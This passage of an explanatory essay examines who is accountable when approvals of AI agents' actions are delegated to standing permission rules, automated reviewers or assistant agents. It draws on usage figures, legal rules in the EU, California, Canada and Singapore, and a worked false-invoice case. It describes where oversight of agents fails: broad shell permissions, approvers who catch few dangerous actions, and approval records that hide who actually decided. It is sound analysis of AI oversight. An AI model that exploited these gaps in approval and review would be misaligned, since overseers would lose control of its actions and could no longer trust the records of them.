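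Classification did not save reviewers any work in Waghmare and Sufi's own test. They replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs and counted how often each rule would have required approval. A rule based on their classes would have required it 1,904 times, and a simpler rule that separated reading from writing would have required it 1,895 times. The class-based rule stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks, while the simpler rule stopped it in 18. All 11 extra catches came from treating a web visit as a possible leak. The runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

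Making more actions reversible seems to help more than labelling them. With YoloFS, the file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, the agent matched the usual 99% success rate on 112 routine tasks, and the user had fewer questions to answer.

Reversibility is also a poor guide to how much an action matters. Most emails can't be unsent but do no harm. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers still lost a Saturday. A company could therefore require approval before actions that are damaging and hard to undo, and have someone review the reversible ones afterwards. The review has to happen before the undo period ends, so a 48-hour period requires someone to check at weekends.

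## Who is accountable when approval is delegated?

When a company requires a person to approve an action that could cause damage, it gets a check on the action and a record of who allowed it. Anthropic's testers showed how poor the check can be, but the record is still useful. A signature under dual control identifies someone who had the power to refuse, and an employer, a court or a regulator can hold that person responsible for the decision.

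A signature can easily fail to establish who is accountable. Suppose a clerk approves a $50,000 payment. If five people share her login, nobody knows whom to ask about it. If her manager punishes every refusal as a delay, she has no real power to refuse. If the record includes her approval but not the bank account she saw on screen, she and her employer can later disagree about what she approved.

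Managers have long delegated approvals, usually to a deputy who can refuse approval and whom the company can discipline. If a manager delegates approvals to software, there may be no such person.

### Four ways to delegate an approval

A standing permission is a rule that allows a whole class of actions in advance. For example, a Claude Code user might allow every command that runs a Python program. The agent then decides which programs to run, including ones it has just written. Afterwards, the settings file contains the rule and the log lists the commands, but nobody approved any particular command.

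Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, which is nearly the same thing because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives. If these are shares of all active users, as they seem to be, about 97% of the people who had written a rule had in effect allowed the agent to run any code. Some 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. That click also creates a standing permission, often in the middle of a task when the user is thinking about something else.

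Auto mode ignores the broadest rules in the settings file but leaves them there, and they take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. An investigator who finds such a rule after an accident also has to find out which mode the agent was in to tell whether the rule applied.

When a person approves a plan, they choose the aim and the agent chooses the steps. The record contains the plan and a log of actions, so a dispute will be about whether an action fell within the plan. If the plan was to "delete old logs" and the agent deleted last week's, people could disagree about whether those logs were old. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online identity, recommends audit logs that could tie each login to a specific authorisation. A company could extend this to actions by making the agent cite the step of the plan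 that authorises each one. Somebody would still have to check the citations, because the agent would write them.

With an automated reviewer, a model decides each case, and the company can log its verdict but can't discipline it. A person has at most decided to use the model. Some users didn't make even that decision, because Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, unless someone had already set a different one. Administrators can also set the default for a whole company, as the healthcare company Garner Health did for all 550 of its employees. An engineer whose agent causes damage may therefore have chosen neither the reviewer nor its rules.

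Some decisions still go back to a person. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords outside the company. A user who wants to take such an action must run the command personally or leave auto mode, and the company can trace either choice.

Approval records are most misleading when an agent approves requests on a manager's behalf. If the manager lets an assistant agent clear her approval queue with her login, the payment system records her name against decisions she never saw. An auditor who samples the month's payments would find a valid approval from an authorised manager on each one and have no reason to look further.

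South warns that agents' actions often can't be distinguished from their users', and proposes that agents prove what a user has delegated to them while remaining identifiable as separate. The payment record would then show that the assistant approved the payment for the manager, but it might not show what she meant to delegate. South contrasts a button click, which clearly signals what someone wants, with the loose instructions that agents have to interpret. If the manager wrote "sort out my approvals while I'm away", she and her employer could reasonably disagree about whether that covered a $50,000 payment to a new supplier. The assistant might also pass the task to another agent, and South finds no clear mechanism for narrowing an agent's authority at each handoff.

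### Who should answer for the decision?

The simplest answer is the person whose name is on the approval. This rule is easy to apply and gives people a reason to read before they approve. Amazon similarly attributed its December 2025 outage to user error.

But holding someone responsible makes them more careful only if care would change the result. Suppose a manager had to repay every false invoice she approved, that each was for $8,400, and that one invoice in 2,000 was false. If she catches 13.6% of the false ones by reading, she saves herself

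$8,400 × 0.136 / 2,000 ≈ $0.57

per invoice. Reading takes two minutes, worth $2, so even under this harsh rule she would do better to approve everything unread. If she had information as good as the fullest screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where people refused 75.8% of unsafe requests, reading would save her about $3.18 per invoice and be worth her time. A company that wants careful approvals therefore has to give its approvers better information as well as responsibility.

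*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) presents the main objection to blaming the named approver. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in complex automated systems, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed and managed it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Control-room operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. No instrument showed the cooling-water level directly, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full during the accident. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters, but news coverage in the following weeks focused on human error. Elish also discusses the safety driver of an Uber test car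 that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver's job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, and she faced possible manslaughter charges when Elish was writing.

Elish argues that blaming the operators hides the role of other people who had as much control or more, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. An employee who has to answer hundreds of approval prompts a day is in a similar position, especially if the company knows that such prompts catch few dangerous actions. The argument is a much weaker defense for a manager who writes a standing rule. Three Mile Island's operators had to interpret confusing alarms during an emergency, but a manager can take a week to write a rule and can change it later.

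The alternative is to hold responsible the people who gave the agent access, chose its reviewer and decided what it could do alone. They can prevent a whole class of losses, while an approver can prevent only the ones she notices. European trading rules already take this approach by requiring a designated person to authorise each algorithm instead of each order.

Responsibility can be spread so widely that nobody feels it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe responsibility for managing agents' risks as shared among developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, none of which can make an agent safe alone. After an accident, each could blame another. A senior person's signature does not solve this by itself, as Knight Capital's wrongly worded certificate showed.

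An approver should be accountable for actions she could see and had the power to refuse, and whoever set the agent's limits should be accountable for actions that nobody was going to see. A company can put this into practice by naming one owner for each agent's limits, much as OpenHands made a person the owner of every pull request its agent opened.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its oversight duties on organisations. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the system's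 automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them.

These duties address part of Elish's concern, because a company that gives an overseer no time or power to refuse may be breaking the law itself. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when overseers understand a system well enough. A company could measure one part of this with planted requests, as Anthropic did.

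Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most agents that pay invoices or write code probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

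Article 14(5) contains a two-person rule. If an AI system identifies someone remotely, for example from their face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

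The Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, says one of the two people can be the system's operator. GitHub is stricter and does not count an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change. The EU rule in effect treats the system as the maker and both people as checkers. That makes sense if the operator only runs the search, but less sense if she already suspects the person it identifies. Two people may also make the same mistake if they check the same blurred photograph, even separately.

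In California, a company can't avoid liability by arguing that its agent acted alone. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. The law does not set out how to divide the blame between an agent's developer and the company that used it.

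A Canadian small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, had already rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on the airline's chatbot, which said passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

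Courts elsewhere may give the case little weight because it concerned wrong information, not an agent that moved money, and the tribunal handles small claims. Its reasoning would still extend easily to a company's payment agent. Both the case and the California law concern a company's liability to someone it has harmed, but they don't settle which employee should answer to the company.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that humans must remain accountable, but accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. It recommends that companies define who is responsible for what, both internally and with suppliers, require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether human oversight still works. The May 2026 version adds monitoring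 of how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond.

IMDA also says companies should tell users what an agent can do, what data it can reach and what the users are responsible for. It is fair to require this before blaming users later. The framework is voluntary, although Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. According to the law firm CMS, the framework also advises tying agents to a supervising user or department that authorises what they do. A named person would be better, because a department cannot explain why it approved something.

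### Financial supervisors and auditors

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a bank that follows EU financial law on internal governance is treated as having met its duty to monitor a high-risk system. The Act therefore largely leaves financial supervisors to decide how closely a bank must monitor a system such as an agent that helps approve loans.

Supervisors have so far said more about controlling agents than about whether an agent can be an approver. FINRA's suggestions, for example, cover tracking and restricting agents. ESMA comes closer to the question in its briefing, under which a trader's approval of each order does not exempt a firm from its automatic limits. It would be strange if an agent's approval did.

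Delegated approvals are hard to audit because each one may look valid, as the access reviews did at the technology company that Acciarri and Sullivan describe. An auditor would need to know which decisions a person made, who wrote the rule behind each of the others, and whether that rule was in force at the time.

### A false invoice

Suppose on 1 March a manager writes a rule allowing the accounts agent to pay any invoice up to $10,000 from a registered supplier if an automated reviewer passes it. In early October, a dishonest employee of a genuine supplier sends an invoice for $8,400 of goods that were never shipped. The agent matches the invoice to an order. The reviewer passes it because the supplier is registered and the amount is below the limit. The payment is recorded as "Approved" under the manager's name.

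| Party | What they decided | Could they have stopped the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | That such invoices could go out without her | Not on the day, but she could have written a narrower rule |
| Finance director | That the agent could make payments, and what the reviewer could see | Yes, by requiring a delivery record from the company's own warehouse |
| Developer of the reviewer | How the model judges a request | Perhaps, if the model could have asked for proof of delivery |
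| Agent and reviewer | That this invoice should go through | Yes, but neither can answer for it |
| Supplier's employee | To send a false invoice | Yes, and is guilty of fraud |

If the company receives 400 such invoices a month, the manager's single decision has covered about 2,800 payments by October. Reading them all would have taken her 93 hours, so it was reasonable to delegate their approval. But the approval should have included a limit on the total amount, because 400 invoices of up to $10,000 could have cost the company $4 million in a month. The finance director seems more responsible for this particular loss, since the reviewer could not have detected it without the warehouse's records.

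A few extra facts would change that. The manager would be answerable for October's loss if the warehouse had told her in July that two paid invoices had no matching deliveries and she had left the rule alone. If her assistant agent had written the rule with her login, the record would look the same, but she might never have known the rule existed.

The supplier's employee committed the fraud, and the company can try to recover its money from the supplier. If the $8,400 belonged to a client, the company would probably have to repay it, and in California it could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone. If the company sued the reviewer's developer there, the developer could not use that defence either, but it could argue that the company was at fault for giving the reviewer too little information. The EU's oversight articles would probably not apply to this agent even after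 December 2027.

To make the next dispute easier, the company could make standing rules expire after 90 days. The manager would then have had to renew hers around the end of May and again in late August, each time with a list of what it had allowed. The company should also keep the rule's history for as long as it keeps payment records. If it kept its logs for only six months, it would have lost the entry from 1 March before the false invoice arrived. The payment record could also show that an automated reviewer passed the invoice under a rule the manager wrote on 1 March, instead of showing "Approved" and her name, and list the documents the reviewer saw.
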